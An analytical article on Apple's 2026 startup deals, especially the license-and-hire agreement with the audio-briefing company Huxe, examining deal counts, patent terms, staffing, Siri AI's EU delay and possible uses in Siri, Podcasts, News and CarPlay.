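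Mendes wrote on October 9 that Huxe was "at least the fourth" AI-related deal Apple had disclosed in 2026. Bergmann repeated the figure in November, citing the Commission's list, but named only two others, Q.ai and Kuzu. The word "fourth" in Mendes's article links to a report from May, *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato* (Mendes). That report names four similar deals, but at least three of them date from 2025, so they don't explain the 2026 count.

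A fresh count has to start with every deal that became public during the year. Most of the dates below come from MacRumors.

| Startup | What it made | Apple's notice to the EU | Made public in 2026 | What Apple got | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ai | Technology that reads facial movements and whispered speech | Date not public | January 29 | The whole company, for a reported $1.6 billion to $2 billion | Yes |
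| Kuzu | A graph database | Date not public; deal completed in October 2025 | February 11 | The company, according to reports | Arguable |
| invrs.io | AI-guided design of optical parts | October 2025 | February 24 | Its only employee and certain assets | Yes |
| Patchflyer | Color.io, a color-grading tool for photos and film | January 2026 | May 11 | The company and its owner, according to reports | No |
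| Animato | Talking avatars | January 2026 | May 19 | A license, the right to hire and patent applications | Yes |
| Rabbit 3 Times | Play, an app-design tool | February 2026 | June 29 | Certain assets and the right to hire | No |
| SigScalr | Software that analyzes computer logs | March 2026 | July 13 | Certain assets and some staff | No |
| PlasmaSolve | Materials science | Early 2026 | August 3 | All the shares, and some staff | No |
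| Huxe | Audio briefings | June 9, 2026 | October 9 | A license and the right to hire | Yes |
| Samplab | AI audio editing | June 2026 | October 19 | Certain assets and some staff | Yes |
| Ascend.io | AI agents for managing company data | Probably June 30, 2026 | October 30 | A license, the right to hire and certain patents | Yes |

Huxe was Apple's fourth deal of 2026 to become public with a startup that clearly worked on AI, after Q.ai, invrs.io and Animato, in that order. Samplab and Ascend.io followed, bringing the total to six. No later AI deal seems to have surfaced by early December, though the Commission's list runs at least four months behind.

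Huxe's place among Apple's 2026 AI deals depends on which borderline cases are counted. It was third without invrs.io, where AI was more a tool than a product. MacRumors' *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed* (2026) describes invrs.io as a company that built open-source software for optics research, with standard design problems and a public leaderboard for the results.

Kuzu, which makes a graph database, could push Huxe back to fifth. A graph database stores the connections between things, such as which scientist wrote which paper. Developers use these databases to give language models facts to look up, but companies with no interest in AI use them too.

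There is less reason to count the SigScalr deal as an AI deal. Schwarzenbach (2026) writes in *Analyse-Software* that SigScalr's main product, SigLens, collects logs and performance data from large computer systems so that developers can find faults. Both AI companies and other businesses, such as banks, run systems like that.

The count also depends on which dates are used. Apple completed the Kuzu deal and reported the one with invrs.io in October 2025. Without those two, Huxe would be Apple's third AI deal of 2026, after Q.ai and Animato. Counting by signing date could exclude those deals too. Apple reported the Animato deal in January 2026 and confirmed the Q.ai purchase on January 29, so it may have signed both agreements in 2025. If it did, Huxe was the only clear AI deal known as of October 9 that Apple had signed in 2026.

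Mendes wrote "disclosed," so the publication date is the right one to use, and the claim holds. But the claim is weak evidence of how busy Apple was in any particular year.

It is also hard to tell whether Apple is making AI deals more quickly. In 2025, Comte counted Pointable as Apple's sixth AI-related acquisition since December 2023. Six more in 2026 would be a clear increase only if the two counts are based on similar definitions of an AI deal.

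Only the Q.ai deal has a reported price. The *Financial Times* put it at close to $2 billion and Reuters' sources at about $1.6 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Apple Acquires Audio AI Company Q.ai*. The difference between the two estimates is nearly 90 times what Huxe raised from investors. At either price, Q.ai is Apple's second-largest purchase, after the headphone maker Beats, which cost $3 billion in 2014.

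### What Apple gets in each deal

Apple bought Q.ai and PlasmaSolve outright. MacRumors began its PlasmaSolve report by writing that Apple would acquire "certain assets" and hire employees, but the notice it then quoted covers the "entire issued share capital," which means the whole company.

Apple acquired certain assets and recruited staff from invrs.io, Play, SigScalr and Samplab. Apple owns those assets, so it can keep competitors from using them. Kolacz (2026) reports in *Apple przejęło Samplab, aplikację do edycji dźwięku z AI* that Samplab's website now redirects to Apple's. The redirect suggests that the assets included the web address.

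Huxe, Animato and Ascend.io instead gave Apple a non-exclusive license and the right to hire some of their staff. Samplab's deal was probably not of this kind, although MacTechNews' *Apple übernimmt nächstes KI-Startup* describes it that way. Kolacz quotes the phrase "certain assets" from the notice, and Belfiore's *Apple rachète Samplab, l'app d'édition audio dopée à l'IA* (2026) also reports that Apple took over part of Samplab's assets.

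Reporters have been similarly imprecise about Apple's older deals. Mendes and ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications* both compare Animato with TrueMeeting and WhyLabs, among others. But according to Boyce (2025), in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*, Apple acquired assets and staff from TrueMeeting, which made digital avatars, whereas it hired employees from WhyLabs, an AI-monitoring company.

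Mendes links license-and-hire deals to regulators' growing attention to full acquisitions. That may explain some of the billion-dollar hiring deals at other companies, but it is less convincing for Apple, which bought all of PlasmaSolve's shares and reported that purchase to the Commission as well. Apple more likely chooses the type of deal based on what it wants. If it wants a few people and the freedom to reuse their code, owning the company too would mainly add paperwork and the company's existing obligations.

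Under both the Animato and the Ascend.io notices, Apple may "make employment offers to and hire certain employees." The Huxe entry, as reported, has nearly the same wording. Apple's lawyers apparently use this as a standard phrase, so readers can't infer from it how firmly Apple intended to hire Huxe's staff or how many of the five it wanted.

In an earlier deal, Apple wanted only part of the team at Prompt AI, which made an app that analyzed video from home security cameras and sent alerts about the people and pets it recognized. Prompt AI's leaders told their 11 employees that some would join Apple and the others would get reduced pay while they looked for work, according to iClarified (2025).

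Products usually disappear around the time of these deals. Apple's App Store no longer has Play or Animato's apps, Kuzu's website is gone, and Ascend.io is "winding down operations." Huxe's closure was therefore normal for a startup that made a deal with Apple. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that the deal led to the closure, though struggling startups are also the most likely to accept such offers. The timing varies. Samplab kept operating until September 17, about three months after its June deal, while Huxe had already closed when Apple sent its notice.

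### Why Huxe's entry has no patents

The three license deals differ in their treatment of patents. Apple also acquires Animato's patent applications, and Ascend.io will assign Apple "certain patents," according to the notice Evans quotes. The Huxe entry, as reported, mentions neither patents nor patent applications.

Apple probably did not take ownership of any Huxe patents, since it mentioned patents in the other two notices but not in the Huxe one. Huxe could still have kept a patent application and licensed it to Apple.

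The startups' ages may explain this. Ascend.io dates from 2015 and Animato from October 2022, so both had years to file applications. Huxe was about a year and a half old when it closed and had spent some of that time on products it abandoned.

Apple has not started a patent lawsuit in more than a decade except to retaliate, according to ip fray, so it may have wanted Animato's and Ascend.io's patents mainly for defense. A startup that is shutting down might otherwise sell its patents to a firm that makes money from lawsuits. That firm could then sue independent developers who sell iPhone apps, for example.

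Patents also affect who else can use a startup's technology. Bergmann points out that other companies could in theory still license Ascend.io's technology because Apple's license is non-exclusive. Even with a license to the code, though, they might need Apple's permission to use any method covered by its newly acquired patents. As far as anyone knows, a company that licensed Huxe's code would not need that permission. On paper, Apple has less control over Huxe's technology than over the other two startups' technology.

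### Do the deals replace the people Apple lost?

In 2025, Apple lost many of the people who built its AI models. Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's own large models, left for Meta that July, and several colleagues followed. In December, Apple announced that John Giannandrea, its longtime head of AI, was stepping down. It hired Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, as vice president of AI. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini would be the basis for Apple's next generation of models.

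Apple was looking for AI companies and staff before most of this happened. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that two senior executives, Adrian Perica and Eddy Cue, were leading the search. Apple had discussed internally whether to buy Perplexity, an AI search startup, which would have given it a known brand and a consumer product as well as engineers. At the time, Apple was behind its competitors and had delayed its improved Siri.

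The deals of 2026 brought in too few people to be seen as a response to these losses. Huxe had five employees and invrs.io had one. Samplab had no more than ten, and possibly only its two founders, according to 杨 (2026), in *苹果收购 AI 音频编辑公司 Samplab*. Even if everyone moved, these three deals would bring Apple at most 16 people, compared with 100 from Q.ai.

The skills don't match very well either, and neither Huxe's nor Animato's work suggests that its team could replace the researchers who went to Meta. Pang's team trained large models, while Huxe and Animato built their apps on models from other companies. Animato's best-known app, Call Annie, gave ChatGPT an animated face for video calls.

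Huxe's team had practice building products that people want to use on top of outside models. That experience is more useful to Apple after the Gemini agreement, because Apple now gets its main model from Google but still has to turn it into an appealing product. Apple may not have planned for the two deals to complement each other.

iClarified notes that some critics blame Apple's slow progress in AI on its preference for small acqui-hires. They have a point, because no number of five-person deals will produce a competitive language model. But Apple had this habit long before its current problems. It bought more AI companies than any other business from 2016 to 2020, according to GlobalData figures reported by MacRumors. The departures of 2025 therefore can't explain the habit, though they may have made Apple keener to find new deals.

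Animato's founder, Francesco Rossi, worked at Apple for seven years before starting the company, according to MacRumors. It is not clear whether he has returned to Apple.

### Is Apple building an audio team?

Q.ai, Samplab and Huxe all worked with sound, and some reports call all three audio companies, so Apple may be assembling the parts of a larger audio project. Q.ai would help devices pick up people's speech, Huxe would help determine what the devices say, and Samplab would contribute expertise in editing sound.

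Apple itself has supported part of this theory, saying that Q.ai had worked on understanding whispered speech and improving audio in difficult environments, according to Pulse 2.0. Built In's *Apple Integrates AI Audio Tech With $1.6B Q.ai Acquisition* connects the purchase with AirPods, which can already translate speech between languages.

Apple has also been interested in generated audio for years. In 2020 it bought Scout FM, an app that produced podcast stations on different topics and worked somewhat like a radio. In early 2022 it bought AI Music, which made soundtracks that changed with the listener's situation. MacRumors covered both purchases. Scout FM's stations seem a lot like Huxe's, but Scout FM had no language model to write new programs for each listener.

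The three startups' work had much less in common. Q.ai's team are experts in sensing, and sound is only one use for their work. The company filed a patent application for a way to detect tiny movements of the skin on a person's face. The method can recognize silently mouthed words and estimate heart rate. Q.ai's chief executive, Aviad Maizels, had earlier founded PrimeSense, a 3D-sensing company that Apple bought in 2013. Bloomberg links PrimeSense to Face ID, the iPhone's facial recognition system.

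Samplab made software for musicians, and its features would not help Siri read an email aloud. If a guitarist recorded a chord with one wrong note, Samplab could change that note without altering the sound of the instrument. It could also separate a song into its instruments and convert a recording into MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound.

Huxe is perhaps the least like an audio company of the three. It bought its voices from other developers, and most of its own work went into choosing the material and writing the script. Huxe could have delivered the same briefing as text and still used much of its technology.

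Other reporters have found different patterns in the same deals. MacTechNews groups Huxe with Samplab as tools for creative people. Bergmann connects Ascend.io with SigScalr because both handled large amounts of data. MacRumors pairs Animato with TrueMeeting, the other avatar company. Each grouping is reasonable, but eleven deals make 55 possible pairs, so some will look related even if Apple had no overall plan.

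The timing doesn't support the audio theory either. Apple reported the Huxe and Samplab deals in June, but it apparently reported the Ascend.io deal that month too. AppleInsider's *AI data handling firm Ascend.io acquired by Apple* (2026) describes Ascend.io's software as a tool for managing company data, with no obvious connection to audio.

Many of the deals fit products Apple already makes. AppleInsider's *AI audio firm Samplab acquired by Apple to boost Logic Pro* (2026) expects Samplab's technology to improve Logic Pro, Apple's music-production software. Logic Pro can already separate instruments and identify chords, but Kolacz notes that editing single notes within a chord would be new. MacDailyNews' *Apple acquires app design tool 'Play'* (2026) predicts that parts of Play will end up in Xcode, Apple's software for making apps. Animato's avatars resemble Memoji, Apple's cartoon faces,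 and the more realistic Personas on its Vision Pro headset.

These are predictions by outsiders, but together they suggest that different teams at Apple sought different people. The music team may have wanted someone who could edit chords, while the developer-tools team wanted designers who knew Play. That explains the range of deals better than a single audio plan would.

The Q.ai and Huxe deals are the most likely to be connected, since both companies could be useful for a voice assistant. But Apple may have bought Q.ai mainly for hardware. Bloomberg's report mentions Johny Srouji, who oversees Apple's custom chips, which is weak evidence for the hardware explanation. If Huxe's staff end up in the same group as Maizels's team, it will be much more plausible that Apple wanted both companies for audio.

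## What could Apple do with Huxe's people and technology?

Apple has announced no plan for Huxe, which is normal for the company. When it bought a podcast search company in 2017, it said "we generally do not discuss our purpose or plans," MacRumors reported.

Reporters have therefore had to guess. Bergmann thinks audio would suit Siri. Scott suggests that Apple could generate shows for its Podcasts app, as does Chawake (2026) in *Apple’s Huxe deal could pave the way for AI-generated podcasts*. The Siri idea is more convincing, because Apple already has access to the email and calendar on people's phones but doesn't yet turn them into a program worth listening to.

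### Siri AI in late 2026

Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant, on June 8, one day before the date of the Huxe notice. Huxe's team therefore almost certainly had no part in the features Apple showed that day.

Siri AI can answer questions from the web, search a user's messages, emails and photos, and carry out tasks in apps. One of Apple's examples is finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that in early tests the assistant could answer complex questions, which the old Siri could not. Apple released a beta in English on September 14, according to Gizmodo. The assistant works on the phone and through CarPlay and AirPods, and in October Apple announced a new HomePod mini speaker that supports it.

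Google's models are part of the system, but it is hard to tell how large a part. Nusca (2026), in *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*, reported the partnership in January. According to Engadget, Apple used Gemini to train the models behind Siri AI. TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* describes a more direct role, in which the phone handles simple requests, Apple's own servers handle harder ones, and a Gemini-powered cloud model handles the most demanding. Apple's June announcement mentions only Apple's models. These accounts may be compatible, since a model with Apple's name can still depend heavily on Google's models.

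iPhone and iPad users in the EU can't get Siri AI at all. In Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, a statement from June, the company blamed the Digital Markets Act. It wrote that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting other companies' assistants. The Commission blamed Apple, as ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported the next day. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, points out that the Commission later published its own account, which differs a good deal from Apple's.

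Mendes (2026) reports in *Tim Cook and EU tech chief hold virtual meeting over Siri AI* that Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had "constructive" talks on June 30. But in October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman still considered a further delay of about five months the best case, which would put Siri AI's European launch around March 2027, according to Van Genabith (2026) in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*. Van Genabith also cites Gurman's view that Apple is using the delay to put pressure on the Commission.

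The restrictions have also grown. In June Apple said EU users would get Siri AI on the Apple Watch, but its Irish website now lists the watch among the exceptions. If Siri gained a morning briefing tomorrow, a commuter in Dublin could play it on her Mac at home but not on her phone on the train.

### A morning briefing from Siri

Bergmann writes only that an audio interface would probably go well with voice-controlled assistants like Siri, but some of Huxe's functions would clearly add something to them.

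Nadia, the imaginary Huxe user with the flight to Denver, could already ask Siri AI when her plane leaves or what her sister wrote, but she would have to think to ask. Huxe's daily briefing would have told her about the message before she knew it existed. Apple's June announcement doesn't describe a briefing like this. The closest feature it mentions is a suggestion on the Apple Watch to continue a recent conversation.

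Apple added a simpler version to the HomePod in 2020, called a personal update. When someone asked, "What's my update?", it covered weather, traffic, reminders and appointments. This was useful, but the set of items was fixed. Huxe tried to choose what mattered that day and connect the items, so someone traveling to Denver might hear the weather there instead of at home.

Huxe's interruption button would add less, because Siri AI already takes follow-up questions. Huxe's voices, which came from other developers, would add almost nothing, because Apple has its own new voices with adjustable pace and expressiveness. Apple's voices run on-device, but only on its more powerful devices, such as the iPhone 17 Pro.

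Apple has an advantage over Huxe in access to private data. An iPhone owner's mail is usually on the phone already, so the owner doesn't have to connect an inbox to an unfamiliar startup. Apple can also search text messages, which an outside app on the iPhone can't read. Martin gave the example of a NotebookLM user who turned a weekend's group chat into audio for Monday's drive. That would be a natural feature for Siri.

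Apple says that its index of personal information stays on the device, and that its servers neither store personal data nor make it accessible to Apple. A briefing would still test people's trust in a new way. Someone who asks Siri for a hotel number expects it to search her email, but she may feel differently about software that reads her whole inbox every morning to pick out what might interest her. A spoken summary that mentions a medical result or a job interview could also be embarrassing if it played on a kitchen speaker instead of through earbuds.

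A daily briefing would use powerful server models heavily. 9to5Mac reports that some Siri AI features have usage limits because they depend on such models, and that most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, allow more use. If each briefing cost ten cents, an invented figure, daily briefings for ten million people would cost $365 million a year. Apple could afford that, but it would have reason to shorten the briefing, generate the speech on the phone, or reserve the feature for paying subscribers.

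**Languages.** Siri AI, like Huxe, started in English only. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* lists the five languages Apple planned to add in October. Apple announced on October 26 that more languages were available. Because of the EU dispute, a French speaker can use the French version on an iPhone in Montreal but not in Paris.

Vránová, who writes for Czech readers, warns that language would hold back features like Huxe's in her country. She is right for now, since Apple did not include Czech in the languages it listed in June for Apple Intelligence, the wider set of AI features that includes Siri AI. A five-minute program also demands more of a language model than a one-sentence answer does, because listeners are less likely to forgive stiffness that lasts five minutes. Google's Audio Overviews show that the problem can be solved,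 but Huxe's English scripts would not help Apple much in solving it.

### Does Apple need the code?

Apple could probably use little of Huxe's technology. Much of Huxe's software must have dealt with problems Apple doesn't have. Huxe had to reach people's accounts from outside and limit what it sent to other companies' models, while Apple controls the phone, the index of the user's information and its own servers. Apple's engineers would have to rewrite most of Huxe's system to make it fit.

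The part of Huxe that chose what to include would be more useful. Apple's engineers could study how it ranked emails and what instructions it gave the model that wrote the script. But IoT For All's reviewer found this part inconsistent, so Apple would be getting a good first attempt at the hard problem and would still have to solve it.

The team's experience is worth more. Its members watched people use this kind of product for almost a year and learned, for example, that the microphone puzzled new users. Apple could learn such things by releasing a briefing and seeing what went wrong, but that would be slower and much more embarrassing. The team is also used to replacing one language model with another, which is useful at Apple because its assistant depends partly on Google's models.

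Even if Apple mainly wanted Huxe's designers, it would want a license so that they could legally reuse their old work. The fact that Apple asked for one therefore doesn't show that Huxe's code will end up in an iPhone.

### Generated shows in Apple Podcasts

Scott suggests that Apple might build AI features like Spotify's into its own Podcasts app. Chawake's headline is also tentative, and the article's description includes this reaction to the prospect: "So... yay, more AI?"

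Apple's podcast app currently helps people find and play shows made by others. When Apple (2026) announced new video features in February, it said the app had millions of shows, automatic chapters, personal recommendations, and transcripts of more than 125 million episodes in 13 languages. Apple uses software to describe podcasts, but it did not mention any software that makes them in that announcement.

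DeepCast, the Huxe function that answered one question with a short audio program, would fill that gap. It would be most useful for subjects too narrow for a real show. Vránová's example is the history of a building you walk past every day. Nobody is likely to have recorded a podcast about it, so a generated episode would not draw listeners away from an existing one.

It would be different if Nadia asked for a program about Denver. Suppose a local historian makes a weekly podcast about the city, funded by advertising. If Apple's app generated an episode for Nadia in a few seconds and put it above the historian's in her search results, the historian would lose a listener to the company that runs the podcast directory. It would be worse if the app had learned about Denver from the transcript of the historian's show.

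Apple has given podcasters reason to expect better treatment. Eddy Cue, who runs its services business, said in February that the company was "putting creators in full control of their content." Apple also has money at stake, because it planned to start charging advertising networks a fee later in the year for ads delivered in video podcasts. A generated show has no host to read ads and no loyal audience to sell to advertisers. In November Apple named *Baby, this is Keke Palmer* its podcast of the year, and people presumably listen to that show for its host.

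Spotify has gone ahead with generated podcasts despite these objections, so they may not stop Apple. Apple could avoid most of them by playing excerpts from existing podcasts instead. Its transcripts and chapters already show which few minutes of an episode are about a given subject, and software like Huxe's could pick several of those passages and write a short introduction to each. The historian would gain a listener, because people would hear the original recording. No reporter cited here has proposed this, but it fits Apple's promises to podcasters better than a wholly generated show.

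### Audio summaries in Apple News, CarPlay and AirPods

The case for these products comes from Huxe's own history as an app for commuters more than from any reporting about Apple.

Drivers can already use five major chatbots in CarPlay, the fifth being Anthropic's Claude (Hall, 2026, *CarPlay now works with five major chatbot apps*), as well as Siri AI. A Huxe-style audio program would still add something, because it keeps playing without the driver's input, such as while they merge onto a highway.

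Siri can already read notifications aloud through AirPods as they arrive. A Huxe-style summary could replace a dozen interruptions with one short report at the end of a run. The technical obstacles are the same as for a briefing in Siri, and this would probably be the same feature, since it would make little sense for Apple to build separate briefings for the car and headphones.

Apple News is a separate problem because publishers own the material. In 2020 Apple added both a daily audio briefing with human hosts and recordings of selected articles. A Huxe live station would let a reader follow a narrower subject, such as a local election, and hear only what had changed since their last visit.

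Apple would need permission for this, and it has been seeking similar permission for Siri AI. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power Siri* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Apple has offered publishers multiyear agreements and discussed a nine-figure budget. TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* explains that Apple would pay only when it used a publisher's work, whereas most AI licenses guarantee a fee for broad access.

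That arrangement would be awkward for generated audio. If a two-minute report on the election combined facts from six newspapers, someone would have to decide whether Apple had used one article or six. The hosts could name each newspaper, but six credits in two minutes would be tiresome to hear. Publishers may also worry that a listener who has heard the summary won't open the article. Some publishers have already left Apple News+, the company's paid news subscription, because they disliked the terms.

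### News errors at Apple's scale

Apple has already had to withdraw one AI news feature. In late 2024, its software began combining notifications from news apps into short summaries, some of which were false. Users of the BBC's app read in one summary that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, though he had not yet played the final. The BBC complained because the summary appeared under its name, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025.

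Apple brought the summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025, about eight months after suspending them. MacRumors writes that the suspension lasted more than a year, which seems wrong. Users could choose whether to have summaries for news apps, and Apple warned that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

Generated audio would make this kind of mistake harder to catch. A darts fan who doubted the notification could tap it and read the BBC's article. Someone listening while driving to work can't do that, and has little time to question one sentence before the next begins.

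The number of listeners also matters. At a hypothetical rate of one serious mistake per thousand briefings, a startup with 5,000 daily listeners would produce five bad briefings a day, and perhaps nobody would write about them. With ten million listeners, Apple would produce 10,000, so a product that was good enough for Huxe might not be good enough for Apple. This also suggests that Apple would begin with calendars and email, where a mistake could still make someone miss a flight, but would harm only that person and wouldn't lead a publisher to complain that Apple had attributed false statements to it.

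### How long earlier podcast deals took

Apple has bought podcast startups before, and the results were slow to appear or hard to see. Pop Up Archive, founded in Oakland in 2012, made tools for transcribing and searching recordings and ran a podcast search engine called Audiosear.ch. Both services closed on November 28, 2017, and news of Apple's purchase followed within days. MacRumors expected the technology to improve search in Apple's podcast app.

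That prediction came true, but it took years. In 2019 users noticed that Apple's search could find words spoken inside episodes. In March 2024, more than six years after the purchase, Apple added transcripts that people could read. It is unclear how much Pop Up Archive contributed to either feature. Speech recognition improved so much in those years that Apple had probably replaced any code it bought.

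Scout FM, the podcast-station app that Apple bought in 2020, has had even less visible effect on Apple's products. The app chose existing episodes to match each listener's tastes. Apple confirmed the purchase but didn't give its plans. AppleMagazine's *Apple acquires Scout FM, a startup that creates smart podcast stations* suggested that the app's support for CarPlay and Amazon's Alexa might help Apple reach more listeners. Apple's February 2026 description of its podcast app includes recommendations and human curation but no stations like Scout FM's. Scout FM's team may have improved the recommendations, but outsiders couldn't easily tell.

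Apple can move faster when a purchase matters to a major product. It bought Siri in April 2010 and included it in the iPhone 4S eighteen months later, in October 2011. If some of Huxe's staff joined in summer 2026, a feature developed at the same pace would arrive around the beginning of 2028. Apple usually presents its new software each June, so June 2027 is the first obvious occasion to announce one, but if no Huxe-like feature appears then, that would prove little.

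### What to watch for

The most useful early clue would be which Apple teams the staff join. A LinkedIn profile showing Martin or Spielman on the Siri team would be better evidence than anything reporters have found so far. Patent applications could also help once they are public, because they name the inventors. People who search Apple's test software for unreleased features might find something sooner.

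| Possible use | What would support it | What would be weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Morning briefing in Siri | Huxe staff on the Siri team, or test software with a scheduled spoken summary of mail and calendar | Better voices for Siri, which Apple was already developing |
| Generated shows in Apple Podcasts | New rules for labeling AI-made episodes, together with a box for typing a request | Better recommendations or search |
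| Audio summaries in Apple News | Publisher contracts that cover generated speech | Payments for written answers in Siri AI |
| CarPlay and AirPods | A summary that starts when the user begins a drive or puts in the earbuds | Support for another company's chatbot |

A two-host conversation would be the easiest feature to mistake for Huxe's work, because Apple could also get it from Google, its partner on Siri. A briefing that reliably kept the sister's message and left out the shoe ad would point more clearly to Huxe, especially if Apple had put some former Huxe staff in charge of it.
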